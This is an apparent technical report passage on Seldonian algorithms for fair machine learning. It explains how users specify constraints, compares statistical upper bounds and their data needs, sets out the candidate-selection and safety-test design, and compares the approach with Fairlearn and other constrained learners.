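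The user can set a separate limit for a subgroup. The Seldonian Toolkit gives the example `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2`, which limits the false positive rate for women in one racial group. The user can also limit the loss of whichever group fares worst, which Thomas and colleagues list as representation disparity. Both approaches become harder as the number of groups grows. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so 1,000 records spread evenly leave 25 in each. With so few records, the algorithm will mostly return NSF (No Solution Found), so the user has to choose which subgroups matter most. Neither approach protects groups that the data don't identify.

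### Who gets to specify

In the 2019 paper, the user chooses *g*. Thomas and colleagues say the user can be nearly anyone, from a child with a LEGO robotics kit to a businessperson fitting a line in Excel. The algorithm's designer also influences the choice by deciding which kinds of *g* the algorithm accepts. For example, a lender using the sample-statistic version could not have entered the four-fifths rule directly. The lender's applicants have no formal role beyond appearing as records in the data.

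This is a weakness when the user and the people affected have different interests. A bank can pick whichever definition its current model nearly satisfies, and the guarantee will hold for that definition. The published examples don't show how to avoid this, since researchers chose the constraints themselves. The Seldonian Toolkit stresses that the fairness definitions in its lending tutorial may not be right for real use.

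Other researchers ask people what they consider fair. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues (2019) worked with a service that carries donated food to charities. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the service's staff each helped build a small model of their own priorities, partly by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. The models then voted on where each donation should go, which produced a ranking of recipients rather than a limit on harm. Participants felt that the models represented their views, and the resulting algorithm improved food distribution.

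Cheng, Stapleton, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, let stakeholders explore the data and predictions of such a system while an interviewer probed their reasoning. This method shows in detail what people object to, but someone still has to translate their objections into a formula.

*Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) describes a method that infers a mathematical measure of fairness directly from a person's choices between classifiers. The method also infers how much accuracy the person would give up for fairness, expressed as a weight much like the penalty weight λ. A user of a Seldonian algorithm would still have to choose a tolerance.

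*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that uses stakeholders' judgments about pairs of individuals as constraints. A stakeholder might say that two people deserve equal treatment, or that one applicant should be at least as likely to get a loan as another. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model that respects these judgments. Jung and colleagues tried it with people's judgments about defendants in the COMPAS data.

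Of the four, Jung and colleagues come closest to combining elicitation with a high-confidence guarantee. They prove that, with enough data, a model that respects the judgments in training will probably come close to respecting judgments about new pairs of people. But their method has no separate safety test with a δ that the stakeholder sets, and it does not return NSF when the evidence is too weak. None of the four fed stakeholders' answers into a Seldonian algorithm. This seems possible, because a judgment about pairs can be turned into a *g* that measures how often the model violates it. Someone would still have to decide whose judgments count when people disagree.

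### Values that resist measurement

Some critics would object to expressing concerns as measurable constraints at all. An applicant refused by a bank may care about dignity, or about getting a hearing from a person, and neither appears in the bank's records. Once an institution has a number to meet, it may also lose interest in whatever the number leaves out.

The best defense of the framework is that the user needs only to recognize a bad outcome, not to explain it. A panel of former applicants could read a sample of refusal letters and mark the humiliating ones, and the share of marked letters would be a good *g*. This works for harms that a person can see in a single case, but less well for harms that take years to appear. Thomas and colleagues mention delayed impact, where decisions that look fair now leave a group worse off later. Measuring that requires records that follow people over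 time. Marking outcomes also doesn't help when people object to having a machine decide at all, because every model the algorithm could return would be unacceptable to them.

Labeling by hand is also slow, so later methods train a second model on examples that people have judged and use it to score harm. The constraint then limits the model's score, which may differ from the judgment those people would have given.

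## Choosing a statistical bound and working out how much data it needs

Once a user has entered *g*, the algorithm needs a high-confidence upper bound, a number computed from the data that exceeds the true value of *g* with probability at least 1 − δ. If that number is zero or lower, the model passes. Several methods can compute such a bound, and they differ in what they assume and how many records they need.

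Suppose a hospital wants a screening model that misses at most 10% of sick patients, with a δ of 0.05. It tests a model on 1,000 sick patients whose records were not used in training, and the model misses 70. The constraint function *g* is the true miss rate minus 0.10. Some bounds would reject this model even though its observed miss rate of 7% is well below the 10% limit.

### Bounds that hold for any distribution

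The best-known bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963:

upper bound = *x̄* + *b* √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *x̄* is the observed average, *n* is the number of records, and *b* is the width of the range of values a single record can take. Each patient counts as 0 or 1, so *b* is 1. The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3.00, so the margin is √(3.00/2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. The upper bound is 10.9%, and the model fails.

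Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the records are independent and that each lies within a known range. The range assumption is hard to avoid. According to *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026), Bahadur and Savage's results from 1956 rule out any useful test of an average that works for all distributions without some such limit. For example, an error that costs 100,000 dollars and affects one patient in 10,000 adds 10 dollars per patient to the average cost, but a sample of 1,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing no cases.

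Solving the formula for *n* gives the amount of data needed. If *m* is the margin between the observed rate and the limit, the model passes once *n* reaches *b*² ln(1/δ) / 2*m*². With a margin of 3 percentage points and δ = 5%, that is 3.00/0.0018, or about 1,665 sick patients. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a model that barely meets its limit needs a lot of data to certify. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the number by only 54%.

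With 1,665 patients, the test will fail about half the time if the true miss rate is 7%, because the observed rate will land above 7% that often. A hospital that wants a 90% chance of passing needs about 2,700 patients.

Hoeffding's bound is wide because it ignores how much the records vary. As Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) note in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, it amounts to assuming the worst possible variance, which is 1/4 for values between 0 and 1. With a miss rate of 7%, the variance is only about 0.065. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the sample variance, *V*, for values between 0 and 1:

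upper bound = *x̄* + √(2*V* ln(2/δ) / *n*) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1))

The 2 in ln(2/δ) appears because the bound splits the allowed probability of failure between the average and the variance, which also has to be estimated from the data. For the hospital, the result is 10.05%, so the model narrowly fails, but it would pass with about 30 more patients at the same rate. This bound suits harms that vary little and data sets with many records. With a few dozen records, the last term is so large that Hoeffding's bound is usually better.

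For yes-or-no outcomes there is no need for either. The Clopper–Pearson limit works directly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of misses among *n* independent patients. It is the miss rate *p* at which the chance of seeing 70 or fewer misses is exactly δ:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

where *k* is the number of misses and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* patients from *n*. Software solves this in one call, as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The answer is 8.5%, and the model passes. Statisticians call the limit exact because its guarantee holds at every sample size. For a single error rate it is the natural choice.

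### Student's t and the bootstrap

Student's t gives a narrower bound by treating the average as normally distributed:

upper bound = *x̄* + *t* × *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the records, and *t* is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's *t*-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for 1,000 records. The hospital's bound is 8.3%, so the model passes. This bound relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent records has close to a normal distribution. The number of records needed for a good approximation depends on the data.

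The bootstrap uses simulation instead of a formula. The algorithm draws *n* records at random from the *n* it has, allowing repeats, and computes the statistic on the new sample. It does this a few thousand times and uses the value that 95% of the results fall below as the bound. Because the algorithm can recompute any statistic this way, the method also works for ratios and other formulas that are hard to handle with Student's t. The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population, including its rare cases.

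The bounds behave differently as harm becomes rarer. These are the 95% upper bounds for 1,000 records:

| Bound | 70 harms | 10 harms | No harms | Guaranteed at any sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 10.9% | 4.9% | 3.9% | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10.1% | 2.7% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.5% | 1.7% | 0.3% | Yes |
| Student's t | 8.3% | 1.5% | 0% | No |

The last entry in the Student's t row is wrong, because a thousand patients without a bad reaction do not prove that bad reactions never happen. When every record is the same, *s* is zero and so is the margin. The bootstrap has the same defect, since resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros.

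### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm can be Seldonian if it relies on Hoeffding's inequality or another guaranteed bound, but it is quasi-Seldonian if it relies on Student's t or the bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues apply the weaker label even when designers declare that their algorithm is only for normally distributed averages, because real averages are only roughly normal.

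Thomas and colleagues still favor quasi-Seldonian algorithms for most purposes, because guaranteed bounds can require so much data that the algorithm almost always returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). Scientists routinely use the approximate methods behind quasi-Seldonian algorithms, such as Student's t and the bootstrap, including in high-risk medical research. Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state their assumptions clearly, since a user may not know which false assumptions an algorithm depends on. They also mention a weaker standard, under which an algorithm need only return models that a third party could not prove harmful from the same data, but they consider its guarantees unsatisfying.

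The comparison with medical research is only partly convincing. In a clinical trial, a statistician can look at the outcomes and pick a suitable test. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm automatically applies its test to any constraint the user enters, and the most important constraints often concern rare harms.

Binomial calculations show how much this matters. Suppose a model may miss at most 10% of sick patients but misses slightly more, so it should pass at most 5% of the time. With Student's t, it passes about 6% of the time when tested on 1,000 patients and about 9% when tested on 200. Now suppose the limit is a severe reaction in 0.5% of patients, the true rate is 1%, and there are 100 records. In 37% of runs, none of the 100 patients has a reaction. Student's t then gives an upper bound of zero and the model passes, more than seven times as often as δ allows. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit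 for no reactions in 100 patients is 3%, so the model fails.

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, measured the same problem for records that take the values 0, ½ or 1, by computing how often two-sided 95% intervals contain the true average across 3,321 distributions. In the worst case, the Student's t interval contained the true average only 6% of the time with 5 records, 12% with 10 and 31% with 30. These figures equal the chance that an outcome with a probability of 1 in 80 appears at least once in the sample. When it does not appear, the interval has no width and misses the true average.

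A Student's t bound is reasonable when the harm is common enough to appear dozens of times in the test data. For rare harms, or for costs where a few cases make up most of the total, the user should use a guaranteed bound.

### Combining intervals

A limit on a single rate needs only one bound. The four-fifths rule limits the ratio of two groups' rates. This ratio has no unbiased estimate, so Giguere's interface has to combine the intervals for the two rates.

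Suppose a model selects 50% of 1,000 people in group A and 42% of 1,000 people in group B. Each rate needs a lower and an upper bound, so there are four bounds in total. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/4, or 1.25%, then all four hold together with probability at least 95%. The Hoeffding margin is √(ln(80)/2,000), or 0.047, while the Student's t margin is about 0.035.

| | Group A | Group B | Largest gap | Smallest ratio, B to A |
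|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Hoeffding | 0.453 to 0.547 | 0.373 to 0.467 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Student's t | 0.464 to 0.536 | 0.385 to 0.455 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The largest possible gap is the top of A's interval minus the bottom of B's. The smallest possible ratio is the bottom of B's interval divided by the top of A's. The model fails the four-fifths rule with either bound, although the observed ratio is 0.84. At the same observed rates, passing would take about 17,700 people per group with Hoeffding's inequality and about 10,000 with Student's t.

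For sums, products, maximums and absolute values, the algorithm similarly looks for the highest and lowest results that the intervals allow. Division gives a result with no upper limit if the interval for the denominator includes zero, which can easily happen when a group is small and its rate is low.

Combining intervals is convenient, but the resulting bound is usually looser than necessary. It allows for both estimates being off by their full margins in the worst directions, which rarely happens when the errors come from two separate groups. Rewriting the constraint algebraically sometimes avoids this problem. B's rate is at least four fifths of A's exactly when 0.8 × PR_A − PR_B is at most zero, and that difference has an unbiased estimate. A second constraint, with the groups swapped, covers the reverse case.

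Each of these two constraints can use the full δ of 5%, because a model that breaks the rule breaks it in only one direction, and the test for that direction passes by mistake at most 5% of the time. With this version, Student's t needs about 2,700 people per group instead of 10,000. Thomas and colleagues split δ in half when they bound the size of a gap in both directions, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

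### Data needs in the résumé problem

Thomas and colleagues compared the two kinds of algorithm on the artificial résumé records, with ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and 200 trials for each amount of data. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records to return a line in more than half of the trials, while the version with Student's t needed about 10,000.

The extra data that the Hoeffding version needed improved observed safety only slightly in these trials. The Hoeffding version never returned a line with a gap above 0.1, and the Student's t version did so in fewer than 5% of trials. However, the errors in this example are normally distributed, which is the best case for Student's t.

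The difference comes mostly from the range *b*. Thomas and colleagues assume that every score lies between −3 and 3. Prediction errors can then range from −6 to 6, and the difference between two people's errors from −12 to 12, so *b* is 24. The standard deviation of that difference is only about 1.4 for a line with no gap. With δ split in half, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 106,000 pairs of applicants to bring its margin down to 0.1. The algorithm also sets aside a fifth of its records for choosing the line, which brings the total to roughly 266,000 records, close to the reported figure.

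The same calculation for Student's t gives about 1,900 records. The algorithm needed five times as many, presumably because it also has to find a suitable line and looks for the most accurate one rather than the one with the smallest gap.

The simulated scores follow normal distributions, which have no limits, and about 8% of group A's résumé scores would be above 3. Unless the simulation cut those scores off, the Hoeffding version also relied on a false assumption about the range. When users enter a range for real data, it is safest to use limits that the measurement itself imposes, such as the ends of a grading scale.

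### Newer bounds

Recent work has removed much of the conflict between guaranteed bounds and small data sets. In 2005 Norbert Gaffke proposed a test for averages that seemed always to hold, but nobody could prove it. Vlassis and Philip Thomas proved it in 2026, as Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) report in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*. For an upper bound on harm, the method works as follows:

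1. Rescale the harm so that it runs from 0 to 1, and add one imaginary record with the worst value, 1.
2. Give all *n* + 1 records random weights that add up to 1, by cutting a stick of length 1 at *n* random points and using the lengths of the pieces.
3. Compute the weighted average.
4. Repeat this many times and take the value that 95% of the averages fall below.

This resembles a bootstrap with one invented worst-case record added, which keeps the bound above zero when the data contain no harm. For yes-or-no outcomes the result is the Clopper–Pearson limit, so the hospital's bound is still 8.5%. Gaffke's method also handles graded harms and prediction errors. In Abraham's comparison with 30 records, its intervals had an average width of 0.27, against 0.47 for Hoeffding's inequality and 0.25 for Student's t. Abraham's software computes an interval in less than a millisecond. Ming and colleagues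 proved that with many records the width matches that of the normal approximation. They also showed that slightly narrower guaranteed intervals exist.

The 2019 résumé experiment predates the proof. With Gaffke's bound, a version of the experiment that carries a guarantee should need about as much data as the version that uses Student's t. With 10,000 records, the test has 4,000 pairs of applicants, so the imaginary worst case gets an average weight of about 1/4,000 and moves the bound by only about 0.003.

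*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops betting-based bounds, which, unlike Gaffke's bound, do not require independent records. To test whether the average harm could be as high as some value *m*, the method uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets, record by record, that the harm will be below *m*. After each record *X*, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(*m* − *X*), where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing *X* and never bets more than they have. If the true average is *m* or higher, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the average is below *m*. The upper bound is the lowest *m* that the method can rule out.

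Since the 1-in-20 limit covers the whole sequence of bets, a user can also check the result as records arrive and stop at any time. This helps with the problem of repeated attempts, because a hospital that gets NSF could keep adding patients to the test of the same model without using a new δ each time, though it would still need a new δ for a different model.

Earlier betting bounds were wider than the normal approximation even with unlimited data. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) closed that gap by basing each stake on the money won so far and the number of records left, so the sample size must be fixed in advance. In the paper's simulations, the intervals were about as narrow as Gaffke's. Randomizing the final threshold made them narrower still, but two analysts with the same model and records could then reach opposite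 verdicts, which would be hard to defend to a regulator.

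## Training a candidate and testing it on held-out data

A high-confidence bound is valid only if it is computed on records that were not used to choose the model. Otherwise the chosen model probably performs better on those records, by chance, than it would on new data, and the bound will be too low. The usual remedy is to choose the model using one part of the data and test it on the rest.

### The algorithm step by step

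UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* sets out the standard design and warns readers that it is only one of many possible Seldonian algorithms. It has four steps:

1. Split the data *D* into candidate data, *D*₁, and safety data, *D*₂. The 2019 regression algorithm puts 20% in *D*₁ and 80% in *D*₂.
2. Search *D*₁ for the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the test. This is candidate selection.
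3. Compute an upper bound on *g* for that one model from *D*₂. This is the safety test.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most zero for every constraint. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" (NSF).

With Student's t, a model passes the test if

*m*₂ + *t* × *s*₂/√*n*₂ ≤ 0

where *m*₂ and *s*₂ are the average and standard deviation of the estimates of *g* from *D*₂, *n*₂ is the number of estimates, and *t* is the 1 − δ quantile. The search can't look at *D*₂, so it predicts the result from *D*₁:

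*m*₁ + 2*t* × *s*₁/√*n*₂ ≤ 0

The prediction uses *n*₂ because that is the size of the held-out set used for the test. It also doubles the margin, because a candidate chosen for its results on the training data tends to do worse on held-out data.

Many search methods can't handle a strict rule like this one, so Thomas and colleagues build it into the score, where lower is better. A line that is predicted to pass is scored by its mean squared error. In the Hoeffding version, a line that is predicted to fail gets *b*² plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds the limit, where *b* is the largest possible prediction error. No mean squared error can exceed *b*², so every line predicted to fail scores worse than every line predicted to pass. Among the lines predicted to fail, those closer to passing score better.

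The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* runs the algorithm on 1,000 artificial records with two constraints, a mean squared error of at least 1.25 and one of at most 2.0, each with a δ of 0.1. The algorithm uses 400 records to choose a line, which has a slope of 0.17. On the other 600, the line's error is about 1.61. The two upper bounds on *g* are −0.24 and −0.27. Both are negative, so the line passes, and together they put the true error between about 1.50 and 1.73. Because the recipe for the artificial data is known, one can calculate the true error by hand, and it is 1.71.

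### Why the test alone carries the guarantee

The proof takes only a few lines. Fix the candidate data *D*₁, and with them the candidate θ.

- If *g*(θ) ≤ 0, the algorithm cannot fail, because both θ and NSF count as safe.
- If *g*(θ) > 0, the algorithm fails only if the upper bound from *D*₂ is zero or lower, and therefore below the true value of *g*(θ). The records in *D*₂ are independent of θ, so this happens with probability at most δ.

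The probability of failure is thus at most δ for every possible *D*₁, and so it is at most δ overall.

The proof holds whether the candidate comes from a neural network, a rival fairness method or a guess, as long as the search doesn't use *D*₂. A poor search leads to more NSF answers but not to more failures. Later methods rely on the same argument. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies these steps to harms that appear only after a decision, and *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) applies them to software that recodes people's records before other models use them.

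When there are several constraints, this design gives a stronger guarantee than the definition of a Seldonian algorithm requires. Suppose there are ten constraints, each with a δ of 0.05, and the candidate breaks at least one of them. The algorithm returns the candidate only if it passes every test, including the test for a constraint it breaks, and it passes that test at most 5% of the time. The chance of returning a model that breaks any of the ten constraints is therefore at most 5%, while the definition allows up to 50%, so the user of this algorithm does not need to divide δ among the constraints.

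### Why the search uses a wider margin

Without the doubling, the search would be too optimistic. UMass calls the doubling "a hack" and says that it matters when accuracy and the constraint conflict.

In the résumé example, the most accurate lines have the largest gaps, so the search goes right up to the edge of what it expects to pass. Suppose it inflates the margin by a factor *c*. The candidate passes if its average on *D*₂ is no more than *c* − 1 test margins worse than on *D*₁. If the two averages differ only by normally distributed noise, the probability of passing is

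Φ((*c* − 1) × *t* × √*q*)

where *q* is the share of the data in *D*₁ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no inflation (*c* = 1) this is 50%, a coin toss. With a δ of 0.05 and a fifth of the data in *D*₁, doubling the margin raises it to 77% and tripling it to 93%. A wider margin has a price, because it forces the search to choose less accurate models and to give up more often on small data sets.

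The number of records does not appear in the formula. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether doubling is enough to make NSF disappear as the data grow, provided that a safe model exists. This calculation suggests that doubling is not enough if the search always ends at the edge. In practice the rate can be higher, since bounds that combine several intervals are wider than needed to cover the noise. It can also be lower, since a complex model can overfit *D*₁, fitting the accidents of those records and doing worse on new ones.

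As printed, the 2019 regression algorithm also inflates the margin less than it seems to. Its search divides by the square root of the number of records in *D*₂, but the test pairs applicants from the two groups and so has only half as many values. This makes the search's margin about 1.4 times the test's. For the résumé data, the same kind of calculation gives a pass rate of about 60% with 10,000 records, which fits the published result for that many records.

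Later researchers have kept the inflated margin. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) explains that a search that computes thousands of bounds from the same records will overestimate the chance that its candidate passes the held-out test, and so will return NSF more often.

Nobody has a general rule for how to split the data between training a candidate and testing it. The Seldonian Toolkit's example puts 40% in the candidate data, while the 2019 algorithm puts 20% there. A routine documented in the toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam search.HyperparamSearch* uses the bootstrap to estimate how likely a candidate is to pass when a given share of the data is held out for the test. The estimate has to use only candidate data, or the choice of split will depend on the test data.

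### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues also tried the regression algorithm on the 43,303 Brazilian students for whom the standard methods' errors in predicting grades had differed by sex. They set both ε and δ to 0.05. They predicted each student's average grade for the first three semesters with a model trained on all the other students.

| Method | Discrimination statistic |
|---|---|
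| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression with a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

Negative numbers mean the method underrated women relative to men. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm kept the gap within the limit, but this slightly increased its mean squared error. Thomas and colleagues warn against interpreting the result as evidence of better predictions for everyone.

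The penalty method did nearly as well with a λ of 1, but a user who picked 0.1 would have removed almost none of the gap. Even with a λ of 1, the error bars left more than a 5% chance that the true gap was above the limit. The last row combines the constraint and the penalty. With plenty of data, the constraint alone leaves the gap just under ε, and adding the penalty lowers it further. A badly chosen λ can't break the limit in this version, because the model still has to pass the test.

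The algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs, but any two of the training sets share all but two students, so the runs are almost the same run repeated. They show that the method worked on this data set, but not how often it would fail on new ones.

### Five fairness definitions and two rival methods

The second study measured failure rates directly. Thomas and colleagues divided the students into those with an average of at least 3.0 and those below it, and trained linear classifiers to tell them apart without access to the student's sex. They ran a separate experiment for each of five fairness definitions, with a δ of 0.05:

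- disparate impact, with a ratio of at least 0.8;
- demographic parity, with a tolerance of 0.15;
- equal opportunity, with a tolerance of 0.2;
- predictive equality, with a tolerance of 0.2;
- equalized odds, with a tolerance of 0.35.

The researchers ran 250 trials for each amount of training data and tested every classifier on a larger set of other students. The comparison included five standard methods and two designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Fairlearn is a software library that began at Microsoft Research. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's predictions, as a stand-in for disparate impact.

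The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every fairness definition and every amount of data. The standard methods usually exceeded it, regardless of the amount of data. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints stayed within the limit in some settings but often exceeded it on small data sets, even for the definitions they were designed to enforce.

On small data sets, the Seldonian algorithms often returned "No Solution Found" (NSF), and some of the classifiers they did return were less accurate. With enough data, they always returned a classifier, and its accuracy was comparable to that of the best alternatives, which were often unfair.

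The comparison somewhat disadvantages the competing methods. Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact, and the 2019 version of Fairlearn included code for only demographic parity and equalized odds. For the other three definitions, Thomas and colleagues had Fairlearn enforce equalized odds with tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. A tolerance of 1.0 imposes no limit, since two rates can't differ by more than 1.

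Fairlearn's tolerance is also defined differently from ε. It limits how far each group's rate may be from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the tolerance, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out. A user who wants a gap of at most 0.15 would enter 0.075. Thomas and colleagues describe the two tolerances as analogous and do not mention this factor of two.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* repeats the study with Fairlearn 0.7.0 instead of 0.2.0. The newer version came close to the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the older one never did. It still broke the limits, and in most trials at most sample sizes it broke the disparate impact limit. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to return a model and to reach full accuracy, but it was the only method that always stayed within the limits.

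This rerun is from the same group as the original and is smaller, with 50 trials for each amount of data, so even a result with no failures can only rule out failure rates above about 6%. The rerun also allows a demographic parity gap of 0.2 instead of 0.15. With Fairlearn's tolerance at 0.1, the gap in the training data could reach 0.2, and a method that stops at the limit in training will exceed it on new data about half the time. Such failures reflect the missing safety test more than the quality of Fairlearn's search.

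### What other constrained learners guarantee

Rival methods also have guarantees, but of a different kind. Fairlearn's method comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). It trains a series of ordinary classifiers and, after each one, raises the penalty for errors that contribute to the most violated constraint. The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the series at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, its true unfairness is at most the limit plus a slack. For most types of model, the slack shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records in each group.

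Their proof loosens the limit during training so that sampling error doesn't rule out the best fair classifier, whereas a Seldonian search tightens it to avoid accepting an unfair one by chance. Fairlearn also always returns a classifier. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge Fairlearn's bounds and suggest using it inside a Seldonian algorithm. By the proof above, its classifier could simply be the candidate.

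A model that only just meets a constraint in training will usually break it slightly on new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem. Its method also splits the data, but uses the second part to adjust the penalty weights during training instead of for a final test. There are only a few penalty weights, so they can't overfit the second part by much, even if a flexible model badly overfits the first. The bound on constraint violations on new data therefore depends on the number of constraints and not on the size of the model.

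For one constraint on a rate, with 5,000 records in the second part, a δ of 0.05 and a precision setting of 0.01, Cotter and colleagues' formula allows the true rate to be about 3.3 percentage points worse than the measured one. Hoeffding's margin for a single model chosen in advance would be 1.7 points, so using the second part to guide training roughly doubles the margin. The algorithms with these guarantees rely on strong assumptions, and Cotter and colleagues ran their experiments with simpler versions that have no guarantees. In simulations, models trained with those versions came closer to meeting the constraint on new data than models trained on all the records, but were slightly less accurate. The benefit was largest for the most complex models.

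Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, ask when learning under constraints is possible at all. In their definition, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its model is within a slack η of the best achievable loss and also within η of every limit on an average. They proved that any class of models that can be learned without constraints can also be learned with them, from a similar number of records:

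*N* ≥ *C*(*d* + log(1/δ)) / η²

Here *d* measures how flexible the class of models is, and *C* is a constant. Their proof assumes one can solve the constrained training problem, which is hard for neural networks. For their practical method, which adjusts penalty weights during training, they proved a weaker result, in which part of the loss in accuracy remains however much data there is.

*Everywhere Learning* (2026) points out that such a guarantee can hold for at least one of the models that minimize the penalized objective, but not necessarily for the one that training finds. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026), the weaker form of the guarantee leaves a fixed excess in the constraint as well as in the loss. *AL-CoLe* (2025) recovers the full guarantee by using a different kind of penalty, if the training problem meets a certain condition.

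| Approach | Promise about the limit | Promise about accuracy | With too few data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split and safety test | Within it, with probability at least 1 − δ | None | NSF |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Within it plus a slack | Close to the best | A model with a large slack |
| Cotter and colleagues | Within it plus a slack that ignores model size | Close to the best, on average | A model with a large slack |
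| Chamon and Ribeiro | Within it plus a slack | Close to the best | No promise |

A lender who must make some decision and can tolerate a small excess may prefer a method that always returns a model. But the lender usually can't tell how small the excess is. Constants such as *C* are unspecified or too large to be useful, so the lender can't use the theorems to determine whether 1,000 records are enough. A safety test checks whether they are enough for one particular model, and it can be added to any of these methods.

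### How users lose the guarantee

The proof needs safety data that had no influence on the candidate, and users can break this condition without noticing.

Information can leak between the two parts. For example, if the same applicant appears twice in the records, one copy may end up in each part. The Seldonian Toolkit takes the whole data set and splits it internally, which prevents some mistakes but not those made before the split. Its *Tutorial E* rescales the exam scores using all the students before the split, so the safety data slightly influence the candidate. This hardly matters with tens of thousands of students, but the influence could be serious if all the data were used to choose which columns to include.

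With leakage, a model does suspiciously well on the safety data and worse in use. The best check is to run the whole procedure, including data preparation, many times on artificial records for which the true *g* is known. If more than a share δ of the runs fail, either information is leaking or the bound is too optimistic.

Repeated records from the same person can make the test too lenient, even when they are all in the safety data. If every applicant appears there twice, Student's t-test is computed with twice as many independent records as there are, and a model exactly at the limit passes a 5% test about 12% of the time. The user should split the data by person and use one value per person in the test.

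Changing the settings after seeing the test result also makes the next candidate depend on the safety data. For example, a user who gets NSF ("No Solution Found") might look at the bound, switch to a simpler model and try again on the same split. The toolkit's advice to respond to NSF with a longer search or different settings is therefore risky unless the user has fresh data for the next test. The problem won't be visible in the final report, but it will be in a dated log of settings and tests. Readers should be suspicious of a bound that only just passes after several changes.

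A user can rerun the algorithm until a candidate passes. With δ = 0.05, ten independent tries can have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass. Reshuffling the same records into a new split for each try doesn't prevent this, because each split is another chance to pass by luck. Other people can detect the repeated tries only from a complete log of the runs.

### After "No Solution Found"

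The simplest response to NSF is to keep the baseline, if its behavior is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues argue that having too little data does not justify dropping the constraints and going back to a method without guarantees, such as least squares.

The user can also collect more data and use the new records as the test. The old safety records can then join the candidate data, since they have already been used for a test. The user can estimate how many records to collect from the old margin. With 2,000 résumé records, the test has 800 pairs of applicants and a margin of about 0.098, so almost no line can pass with a limit of 0.1. Halving that margin would take 6,400 test records. The second attempt also raises the total risk to 2δ, unless the user planned for it.

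A user who plans to make several attempts divides δ among them in advance. For example, ten attempts at δ = 0.005 each keep the total risk within 5%. With Student's t, each test then needs about 2.5 times as much data as a single test at δ = 0.05 to get the same margin. The attempts can share one set of safety data if the user fixes the rule for choosing the next candidate beforehand and learns nothing from each test except that it failed, because every candidate then depends only on *D*₁. If the user sees the bounds, the next attempt needs fresh safety data.

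The last option is to renegotiate the limit ε with the stakeholders. Suppose the limit was 0.1 and the candidate model's upper bound on the gap is 0.13. That bound is valid whatever the limit was, so the employer can show it to the applicants' representatives and ask whether they would accept 0.13 for this model. If they agree, the model needs no new test. If the employer instead runs a new search with the looser limit, the resulting model needs its own test. The employer cannot adjust δ in the same way, because raising it after seeing the data until the model passes leaves no guarantee at any stated level.

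## Changing a decision policy using records of past decisions

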